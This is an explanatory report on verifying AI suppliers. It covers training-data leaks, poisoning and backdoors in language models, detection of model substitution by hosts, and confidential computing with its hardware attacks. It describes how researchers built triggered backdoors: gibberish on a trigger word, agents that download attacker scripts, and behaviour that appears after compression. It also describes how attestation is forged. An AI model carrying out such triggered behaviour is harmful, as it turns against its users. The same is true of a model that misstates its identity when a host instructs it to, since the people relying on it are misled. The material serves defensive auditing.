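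The best control against customer data leaking from a model's weights is for the supplier not to train on that data by default. If the supplier keeps to this, the customer's prompts and files never enter the weights, so extraction rates don't matter for that data.

If the customer wants a model fine-tuned on its data, the supplier should first remove duplicates from the data and replace names, account numbers and other identifiers with placeholders. Software that removes only identical files will leave thirty drafts of the same contract, or a signature repeated in thousands of emails, so the supplier must also check for repeated passages. Detection software will miss some identifiers, and a description such as "the only heart surgeon in Leeds" can identify someone even when all the identifiers have been replaced.

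The customer can then test the tuned model for leaks by planting invented account numbers in the training data. It adds twenty numbers, some once and some ten times, and keeps another twenty out as a comparison. After training, it prompts the model 3,000 times with the words that precede each planted number. If a number never appears, the chance (p) that the model produces it in one response to that prompt is probably below 0.001, because a higher p would have produced it at least once in at least 95% of such tests. Another prompt might still extract the number, so the test can reveal a leak but can't rule one out. If only the numbers planted ten times appear, the supplier needs to remove more duplicates or train for fewer passes over the data.

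The tuned model and the cache should each serve only the customer whose data it contains. With the supplier's permission, a customer can check the cache by using Gu and colleagues' method with two accounts that belong to different organisations. The customer should run the test through the application its employees will use, because a direct test of the inference host would have missed the sharing that Fahey found.

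## Experiments on whether a model has been altered or replaced

A supplier that keeps a customer's data safe may still not run the model it promised. Someone may have altered the model by tampering with its training data or its file, or the inference host may have replaced it with a cheaper one. An altered model can behave normally until an attacker exploits the alteration, so researchers mostly study alterations they planted themselves. A replacement affects ordinary answers, so an outsider can measure its effects.

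### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

During training, a model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. An attacker can exploit this by publishing documents in which a rare phrase, the trigger, comes just before the behaviour the attacker wants. If the developer collects those documents from the web for training, each one strengthens the link between the phrase and the behaviour. Almost no other document contains the phrase, so the rest of the training barely weakens the link. The finished model works normally until somebody puts the trigger in a prompt, or in a web page or email that the model reads.

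*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker has to control a certain percentage of the training data, as researchers used to assume. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

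The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish in response to a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Anthropic says they made each poisoned document by taking up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, then adding the trigger followed by 400 to 900 random tokens.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

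Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The 250-document result has important limits. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, a simple behaviour that does little harm, and no model in the study had more than 13 billion weights. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch to German weakened slowly as training continued on clean text. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, not writing enough of them.

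### More harmful backdoors

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and whether it survived later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on a poisoned collection of web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The poisoned text trained the agents to download and run a script from the attacker's website in response to certain triggers. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a targeted company's machines.

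The backdoor survived in all three agents. Over 32 attempts at each prompt containing the trigger, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of the prompts, the middle-sized agent for 51.9%, and the smallest for 13.1%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command.

This attack needed much more poison than the gibberish one. The poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using a rarer trigger that an attacker would have to plant, the largest agent produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. That rate might still satisfy an attacker who needs just one success, but it would be wrong to say that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

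The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing. For example, one note about a routine software repair mentioned that a certain path now called for the attacker's command. Documents like this worked far better (92.7%) than imitation conversations between a user and an agent (3.2%). They are also harder to filter out because they have no unusual format to search for.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's general quality falls as the poisoned percentage of its training data rises. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because Halder's team measured quality on clean text and tested no triggers. The two results suggest that an attacker can plant a simple backdoor with too little poisoned data to harm the model's ordinary performance.

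### Poison in fine-tuning data

Customers have more reason to worry about fine-tuning, where datasets are small and often come from several sources. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes attacks that used only ten poisoned examples. In one attack, the examples contained seven different years, and the tuned models produced 39 different years on average. Someone searching the models' answers for the original seven would have missed most of the effect.

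Checking each dataset separately can also fail. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without the name Michael. A model fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

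Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists helped the model link German to the name rather than the task. The task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists, so those lists alone don't establish which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence. In a more worrying version of the experiment, adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers under a particular instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

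A supplier could inspect two datasets, find nothing wrong with either, and still create a backdoor by combining them. The customer should ask whether the supplier tests the tuned model as well as the data used to tune it, and who can add examples to that data.

Some developers build a new model by training it to imitate an older one. This removes many backdoors but not all. In tests on image classifiers, *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that when the imitation used clean pictures, artificial triggers almost stopped working in the new model, but a backdoor tied to a property that ordinary pictures already have still worked more than 96% of the time.

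### Why acceptance tests miss a trigger

Customers usually try a model on a sample of their own work before they start using it, but a backdoored model can do that work as well as a clean one. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

The customer would find the backdoor only if a test happened to include the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possible sequences. Trying them all would take more than thirty years, even at a million tests a second. Testing phrases similar to the trigger doesn't help either. Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled their triggers, and the models mostly behaved normally.

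A trigger that occurs naturally in the customer's work is easier to find, because the customer can run its tests with its real folder names, product names and document templates instead of generic examples. If the model is an agent, the customer should run these tests on an isolated machine, in case one of them triggers harmful actions.

Backdoor scanners look for an unknown trigger. Some search for a short phrase that sharply changes the model's output, which is easier when the person searching knows what the bad output would look like. Others examine the numbers inside the model as it runs. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a simple detector of the second type predicted almost perfectly when their test models were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and a real attacker's might leave different traces.

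*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test of a model's answers will find, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Real attackers may be less careful, so scanning is still worthwhile. But if a supplier says its scan found nothing, the customer should ask which kinds of backdoor the scanner has caught before and how often it raised false alarms.

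Hu and colleagues think limiting the agent's actions is a more practical defence than guaranteeing clean training data. As with prompt injection, this works whatever the attacker writes, because an agent that can't download and run unknown programs can't carry out the attack.

### Model files, signatures and records

An attacker who can't influence training may tamper with the model file instead. Pickle, the older Python format for saving models, let Wiz run its own code on Hugging Face's machines. A newer format, safetensors, contains only the weights and a short description of them, so loading it doesn't run any code. Some models also come with separate program files, which the customer has to check too.

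File scanners can recognise many dangerous pickle files, but attackers can evade detection. In 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged as dangerous. Each model's file was broken partway through, but the attacker's code was at the start, so it ran before the loading program reached the fault. A supplier that uses open-weight models should choose safetensors where it can, and open any other format on a machine with no credentials and no network connection.

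A model file in a safe format can still contain the wrong weights. The company Mithril Security demonstrated this in 2023 by editing an open-weight model to give a false answer about the first moon landing and uploading it under a name that differed from the original developer's by one letter. The file contained no malicious code, and the model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test.

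A cryptographic signature would have exposed this trick. The developer computes a hash of the model file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The customer or supplier has to get the public key from a trustworthy source, because an impostor can sign a file too. Add-on programs need the same check, since attackers have reached customers with a tampered extension served through Cursor.

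Signatures can't detect poisoning that happened before the developer signed the model. A developer that unknowingly collected 250 poisoned documents would still sign the resulting model. Provenance records help by listing the base model, datasets, programs and steps that produced the file. A bill of materials similarly lists components and their versions, in a form that software can search. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe models and datasets as well as ordinary software.

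These records are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a supplier with good records can identify within minutes every model that used it. An entry that lists only "public web data" would not help, so the customer should ask to see a real record before relying on the supplier's records.

When an inference host compresses a model, it creates a new file with a new hash, and the developer's signature no longer applies. Compression can also activate a hidden behaviour. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved normally at full precision and harmfully after a common kind of compression. The host should therefore sign the compressed file, record which original it came from, and run its safety tests on the version it serves.

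### Why a host might replace a model

Large models need expensive machines, so a host can save money by serving a compressed version while charging for the original. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bits per weight, the model needs 70 gigabytes and just fits, and at 4 bits it needs only 35.

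A host might also send some requests to a smaller model, or to a different one when the requested model is busy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the host may mean no harm, but the customer's earlier tests no longer apply to the model it is using.

The obvious checks don't work well. Cai and colleagues asked models what they were and generally learned only the family name, such as Gemma, not the size or the level of compression. A host can also hide an instruction telling the model to give another name. Cai and colleagues then trained programs to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's, but these did no better than guessing. Scores on standard tests were often too close to tell the models apart. Compressing one 70-billion-weight model to 8 bits lowered its score on a general knowledge test only from 78.2% to 77.8%.

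An auditor checking a hosted open-weight model against a reference copy has to compare patterns across many answers, because individual answers can differ even when the model is the same and randomness is turned off. Cai and colleagues tried exact matching with 100 prompts, and none of the services they tested matched the reference copy on all of them. Differences in hardware and software can change a token, which may then change everything after it.

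### Comparing a host with a reference copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced the approach in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the host and several from a trusted copy of the model. A function k measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. If x and x′ are answers from the host, and y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, the test estimates:

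E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here E means the average. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and the result is close to zero. To find how far from zero the result could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it each time. Gao's team tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave answers statistically different from those of Meta's released weights.

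A host can weaken the test by replacing the model for only some requests. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the test performed at about chance level when the host sent 20% of requests to a compressed version. The host can also watch for an auditor's repeated prompts and answer those with the right model. Cai and colleagues considered token probabilities a better signal than text, but many hosts don't reveal them. They considered hardware attestation the strongest check.

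In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the audit harder for the host to recognise by sending each prompt only once and taking the prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, they also generate 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. At each point in an answer, the trusted copy lists the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the answer's score depends on how far down these lists its tokens tend to fall. The researchers then check where the host's score ranks among the 100. These ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest if the host is running the same model, and bunching indicates that something differs.

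This test usually did better than Gao's at detecting models compressed to 4 bits, but neither could reliably detect compression to 8 bits. Zhu and colleagues also tested live services and found strong differences at two hosts of a small Llama model. At another service, Gao's test flagged a difference because the service had left out the space at the start of each answer. The difference mostly disappeared when the researchers put the space back. A statistical difference can therefore have an innocent cause, so an auditor should look at the answers before accusing the host.

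### An audit with API-TAIL

Honest hosts may run the same model with different settings. One of the most important is temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Hosts may also discourage repeated words or add a standard instruction to every prompt. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test that allows for these differences. They reasoned that changing a setting shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give.

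The auditor runs each of the host's answers through a trusted copy of the claimed model. At each token t, the copy gives the probability of the token that the host returned. The surprisal s_t is the negative logarithm of this probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. The copy's probabilities also give the average surprisal to expect at that point, H_t, and its variance, σ_t². The auditor adds these up over the whole answer:

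S = Σ(s_t − H_t)

V = Σσ_t²

z = S / √V

The score z measures how many standard deviations more surprising the answer is than expected. Suppose the copy gives an expected total surprisal of 60 for an answer, with a standard deviation of 5. If the actual total is 78, then z = (78 − 60) / 5 = 3.6. A score above 3 should be rare for an answer that came from the claimed model at the right temperature.

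The auditor doesn't know the host's temperature, so they try every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and pick the one that brings the sum of all the z scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that affects every answer. The auditor then counts the answers that still have a z above 3.

To decide how many such answers are too many, the auditor runs the trusted copy under 16 to 19 different honest settings. For each setting, the auditor finds a count that at least 95% of honest audits don't exceed, then uses the highest of these counts as the limit. In the main experiments, the limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

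If a customer sends 200 requests to a host that secretly passes 10% of them to a cheaper model, about 20 answers should come from the substitute. The customer counts an answer as odd if it scores above 3, and the limit is 7 odd answers. If half of the substitute's answers score above 3, the count should be about 10 and the customer will usually catch the host. If only a quarter do, the count will be about 5 and the host will usually pass. The requests cost less than $0.16, and scoring the answers takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

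Mei and colleagues checked the method on 26 endpoints (addresses at which hosts serve a model) that they had classed as honest. It wrongly flagged one endpoint in 6.9% of audits, the highest rate, and most of the others in well under 1%. They then simulated cheating by mixing real answers from substitute models with answers from the claimed one. The table shows how often a 200-request audit detected a host that replaced 10% of its answers. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and long ones had up to 400.

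| Claimed model | Substitute | Detected with short answers | Detected with long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
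| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings. All three failures involved the previous release of the claimed model. In the worst case, the audit detected no substitutions, and doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help. That release was much easier to detect when it came from an outside provider, so the test may partly measure how a company runs a model, not just which model it is.

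The method is also a poor test for compression. Mei and colleagues counted some compressed versions as honest settings, so a host that compresses the model can pass. Endpoints that used 4-bit weights nearly always passed when answers were short. A customer that has paid for full precision therefore needs other evidence.

In the same comparison, the tests by Gao's and Zhu's teams detected none of the substitutions. But Mei and colleagues, who work for the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted the rival tests themselves and chose the range of settings that counted as honest. Another team should repeat the comparison before anyone dismisses the older tests.

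At a false-alarm rate of 6.9% per audit, an honest host that is audited every month has about a 58% chance of failing at least once in a year. The customer should repeat a failed audit with new prompts and ask the host about its settings before drawing a conclusion.

The largest limitation is that the auditor needs the claimed model's weights. A customer can use API-TAIL to check a provider that hosts Qwen or Gemma, but can't use it to check the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic.

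### Resellers that misstate their model

A customer that buys a closed model from a reseller can compare it with the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at lower prices or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested eight models at each of three popular services.

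The researchers sent each of the 24 endpoints prompts designed to bring out differences between models, then compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial where the researchers knew which model each endpoint ran, the method wrongly flagged endpoints running the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, it would be expected to wrongly flag about one of the 24 endpoints. However, the trial covered only three models, and some of the 11 mismatches were between closely related versions.

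A service could pass this check and still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell why from the answers alone, and they warn that their results don't prove that any reseller intended to deceive.

Fifteen of the 17 services came from individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four services had closed by the time the study appeared. A supplier should be able to show that it buys its models from the developer or from a reseller the developer recognises, and an invoice is better evidence of this than a statistical test.

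### Version pinning and regression tests

Customers of closed models have to rely mainly on version pinning and their own repeated tests. Many developers offer a model under both a general name, which moves to the newest version, and a dated one, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Pinning means always requesting the dated version, so the customer can test a new version before switching to it. If an application supplier chooses the model, the contract should require the supplier to pin the version.

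A customer can specify an open-weight model more exactly by giving the hash of the file, the number of bits per weight and the serving software. If the model is hosted, the customer still has to trust the host to follow that specification. Relying on a dated name for a closed model also requires trust, because the provider can change the model that runs under that name.

A regression test can show whether a change to the model affects the customer's work. Suppose a company uses an assistant to find renewal dates in contracts. Before going live, it chooses 200 contracts whose renewal dates it knows and tests the assistant on them ten times. The assistant gets between 181 and 187 right each time. The company then repeats the test every week, through the same application its employees use. If the score drops to 172, it runs the test again and, if the result is similar, asks the supplier what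 changed.

This test detects large losses in accuracy more easily than small ones. If a host sends 10% of the requests to a model that gets only 60% of the dates right, the average score falls from 184 to about 178, which is only just outside the normal range. The company can make the test more sensitive by adding difficult cases. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one of the apparent substitutes scored within two percentage points of the advertised model on science questions, but on competition mathematics it scored only 3%, compared with 14% for the advertised model.

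The test should also include requests the model ought to refuse, because a change may affect safety without affecting accuracy. The company should keep the questions private and replace some of them regularly, so that a host can't recognise them and send them to a better model. It should save every answer with the date and the version name the service reported. If the supplier later denies that anything changed, the company can show the supplier the answers from before and after.

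## Hardware proof of how a model is run

Repeated tests can show that a model's answers have changed, but not who was able to read the prompts. Confidential computing can provide some evidence of that by using features of the processor to keep the machine's operator out of the memory where the model runs, and to sign a statement of which software is running there.

### How a confidential machine works

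An inference host can normally read everything on its machines, because its administrators control the software that manages the virtual machines. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts memory with a key that the management software never receives, and decrypts the data only inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets encrypted data. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

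Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so those need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the graphics processors, and between graphics processors. The operator can still switch the machine off but shouldn't be able to read the prompts, answers or weights.

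### Attestation step by step

Encrypted memory alone wouldn't protect the customer, because the operator could start the machine with software that copies every prompt to a log. The customer has to know what is running before it sends anything. Suppose a law firm wants a host to summarise a contract:

1. The machine starts, and the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. The graphics processor measures its own firmware and settings.
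2. The firm's program sends a random number. The main processor puts this number, the hash and a public key created inside the machine into a report. It signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The graphics processor signs a report of its own.
3. The firm's program checks both signatures and compares the hash with the published value for that software. The random number shows that the report is new.
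4. If everything matches, the program encrypts the contract so that only this machine can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The machine decrypts the contract, runs the model and encrypts the summary before sending it back.

A confidential machine loses its memory key when it restarts, so stored files need a longer-lived key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a service that gives this key only to machines that pass attestation.

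The hash in step 1 often leaves out the weights, because the machine loads them later from a disk. To prove which model is running, the measured software has to hash the weights too and add the result to the report. With an open-weight model, the customer can compare that hash with the developer's. With a closed model, the customer can compare it with an earlier hash to see whether the weights changed while the version name stayed the same. *PAL*M* (2026) presents a way to attest other properties of a model using Intel's and Nvidia's hardware.

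### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that a chip with a genuine manufacturer's key reported a particular measurement, but it doesn't prove that the measured software is trustworthy. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) states that the technology "protects the execution environment, not the program running inside it." If the published program sends prompts to an outside log, the attestation will still be valid, because it confirms only that the customer has reached that program.

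Attestation, like a signature on a model file, can't reveal poisoned training data. Prompt injection works as well inside a confidential machine as outside it, and the answers can be just as wrong or harmful. The protection ends when the answer leaves the machine, so the host's hardware can't stop the law firm's application supplier from decrypting the summary and keeping it for five years.

The signature also does not show who has the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that the report does not identify the cloud provider, so the same software running on a genuine chip in someone's flat could produce an equally valid report.

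Tying the report to the customer's connection, as in step 2, is also harder than it looks. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of doing this and found that, with all seven, an attacker could divert the customer's data to another machine after the customer had verified a legitimate one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

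On machines with several graphics processors, the hardware proof may leave out part of the system. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined Nvidia's B300, which lets several customers share the links between chips. A customer could verify that each chip was in confidential mode, but could not yet verify the program that manages the links or the routes it had set.

### Services that use it

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests that are too complex for the user's device. Apple introduced it in 2024 on its own chips and in June 2026 announced an extension to Google Cloud, using Intel and Nvidia processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and Apple will publish all the binaries (finished programs) for inspection. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google machines in the system.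 Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen key isn't enough to forge it. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

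Outsiders can check less of Google's own Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for phone apps. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing it, but the scope excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform. The reviewers found a timing leak that could reveal who had sent a request. The Hacker News reports that Google considered the risk low because many users' traffic hides the signal. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises the service as hard to verify, since Google has published neither the source code nor the binaries. Google describes the outside review as a first step and plans to allow deeper independent checks.

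Large model developers have only recently made comparable offers to businesses. Cohere, a Canadian developer, added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for running models on machines reserved for one customer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. OpenAI announced on 25 November 2026 that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). Most of OpenAI's customers therefore can't rely on it yet.

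*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) presents a design that *OpenPcc* describes as a high-level overview without a working implementation. In Anthropic's summary of the design, the customer's request is readable at two points, the server that receives it and the "trusted loader" that passes it to the model, so both would need to run in protected environments. If a supplier attested only the loader, the attestation would not cover the server.

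Smaller hosts such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sell private inference. *Is private inference real yet?* publishes automatic checks of such services. For one model listed by Venice, the check found no attestation, and other checks timed out. Even a passed check doesn't guarantee end-to-end privacy. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter disconnected three providers after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. Phala, which offers only private inference, was apparently one of the three. This doesn't show that anyone broke the hardware, because a prompt can leak before it reaches the protected machine.

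### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same Nvidia B200 machine with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode slowed inference by about 1–3% with well-chosen settings and by 30–40% with standard software. It slowed training on eight chips by 10–13%.

The large slowdown comes mainly from communication between the main processor and the graphics processors. The encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds to each job the main processor sends. One common program sent about 185 jobs for each step of an answer, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Preparing the jobs in advance and sending them as a bundle removes most of this delay. On eight chips, the slowdown was also greater for short answers, at about 14% for 256 tokens compared with about 1% for 2,048.

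Both researchers work for Confidential AI, which sells this kind of service, and they didn't measure how long attestation or starting a machine takes. But their comparison was well controlled, and it suggests that a supplier that refuses confidential computing, saying it would lose a third of its capacity, may have the wrong settings.

### Attacks on the hardware

Since September 2025, researchers have broken the protection of Intel and AMD processors in several ways.

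| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | A $50 device in a server with older DDR4 memory | Access to protected data on Intel (SGX) and AMD |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | A device costing under $1,000 and control of the operating system | Theft of Intel attestation keys; forged reports; theft of signing keys on AMD |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host machine | Reading AMD confidential machines; forged reports |
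| TDXRay (2026) | Control of the host's software | Reconstruction of prompts on Intel |
| Mior (September 2026) | Control of the host's software | Reading and changing memory on AMD; forged reports |
| DDRop (September 2026) | A $159 device, brief physical access and control of the host's software | Reading memory and forging reports on Intel; interference with AMD machines |
| SKYFALL (November 2026) | Control of the host's software | Leakage of data from AMD confidential machines |

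The TEE.fail attack exploited a shortcut in how these processors encrypt memory. They turn the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text until the key changes (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot, and recorded the scrambled text as it passed. They built the interposer from second-hand parts; earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

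The researchers then watched an Intel processor sign an attestation report. The signing program looks up values in a table, and each lookup depends on a few bits of the secret key. The researchers knew what every table entry looked like when scrambled, so they could tell which entries the program had read. A single signature gave them the whole key, which let them sign a false report on any computer. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another machine as their own while running the model without protection.

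The chip makers don't plan to fix this on current processors. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that its product doesn't cover physical attacks, and Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the encryption with an update. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat this technology should stop.

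Schneier's objection is strong when a supplier says customers needn't trust the company that runs the machine. That company can give a technician physical access to the server, and KU Leuven (2025) lists maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for Battering RAM. The hardware protects better against an administrator working remotely or an intruder using stolen credentials, because neither can insert a circuit board. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported no evidence that criminals had used TEE.fail.

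Guarding a data centre doesn't prevent forged reports, because an attacker can steal a key from a second-hand server and use it to impersonate a machine in that data centre. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the machine's location or accepting only processors on an approved list. Apple's hardware ledger could support such a check.

DDRop instead uses the interposer to make the memory discard chosen writes, so the processor reads old data without detecting the error. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used this to replace the measurement of a machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one, so that a machine with a backdoor passed attestation. Intel's optional stronger memory protection prevented some of their attacks but not this one. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026),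 DDRop is the first attack to change data, rather than just read it, on an up-to-date TDX machine.

Attacks that need only software are a greater concern for customers, because a remote intruder may be able to carry them out. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover prompts without decrypting any memory. Before a model can process a prompt, a program on the main processor looks up the number for each token. The operator can't read the prompt, but can see which parts of memory the program touches, and these reveal the words. Protecting the graphics processor doesn't help, because the leak happens before the prompt gets there.

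The researchers wrote a lookup program that accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the prompt. They warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) also states that software inside the protected machine can prevent the leak, so each supplier has to make that change itself.

AMD's processors have had repeated problems. Uko reports in Tom's Hardware that AMD released firmware to fix Fabricked on three generations of chips. *Mior* (2026) later attacked the same internal connections in another way and could again forge reports. *SKYFALL* bypasses existing defences against an earlier leak in the processor's cache. A customer relying on AMD hardware should therefore ask which firmware version the host runs and when it was installed, and check that the attestation reports the same version.

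### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer without relying on a chip maker. The host first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given prompt. If the proof system is sound, a host that used a cheaper model can't produce a valid proof. This would give a customer of a closed model firmer evidence than statistical tests, which need a reference copy of the model.

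Producing a proof still takes far too long for everyday use. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-weight model. A graphics processor can do the same calculation without a proof in about a second. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, but the smallest version of that model has only about 0.12 billion weights. Even a method a hundred times faster than *zkLLM* would add about nine seconds per run, and leading commercial models are much larger.

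Spot checks would take less computing than proving every answer. Suppose a host records a commitment to every answer, and the customer later picks 50 at random and demands proofs. If the host used a substitute model for 10% of its answers, the customer would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of catching it. The 50 proofs would take about half a day of computing for the larger of those models.

A proof of this kind doesn't hide the prompt from the host. Other cryptographic methods can, but *OpenPcc* considers confidential hardware far more practical.

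### Hardware for guarding weights

Confidential computing can also protect a developer's weights from the customer. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, SpaceXAI (working with Dell) and the speech company Deepgram (working with Fortanix) use it to keep their weights secret on machines at customers' sites. The physical attacks are especially relevant here, because the customer has the time and access to open the machine.

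Some experts want hardware built for this purpose. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements to AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof "secure weight module" came eighth. The module is still a proposal, and one design would decrypt the weights only inside a sealed device and limit how much data could leave it. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, the device could send out roughly 25,000 tokens of text every second, but a thief would need almost four months to copy a terabyte of weights.

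This would mainly benefit the developer, though it would also make it harder to steal any customer data memorised in a fine-tuned model's weights.

### What to ask a supplier that says "confidential"

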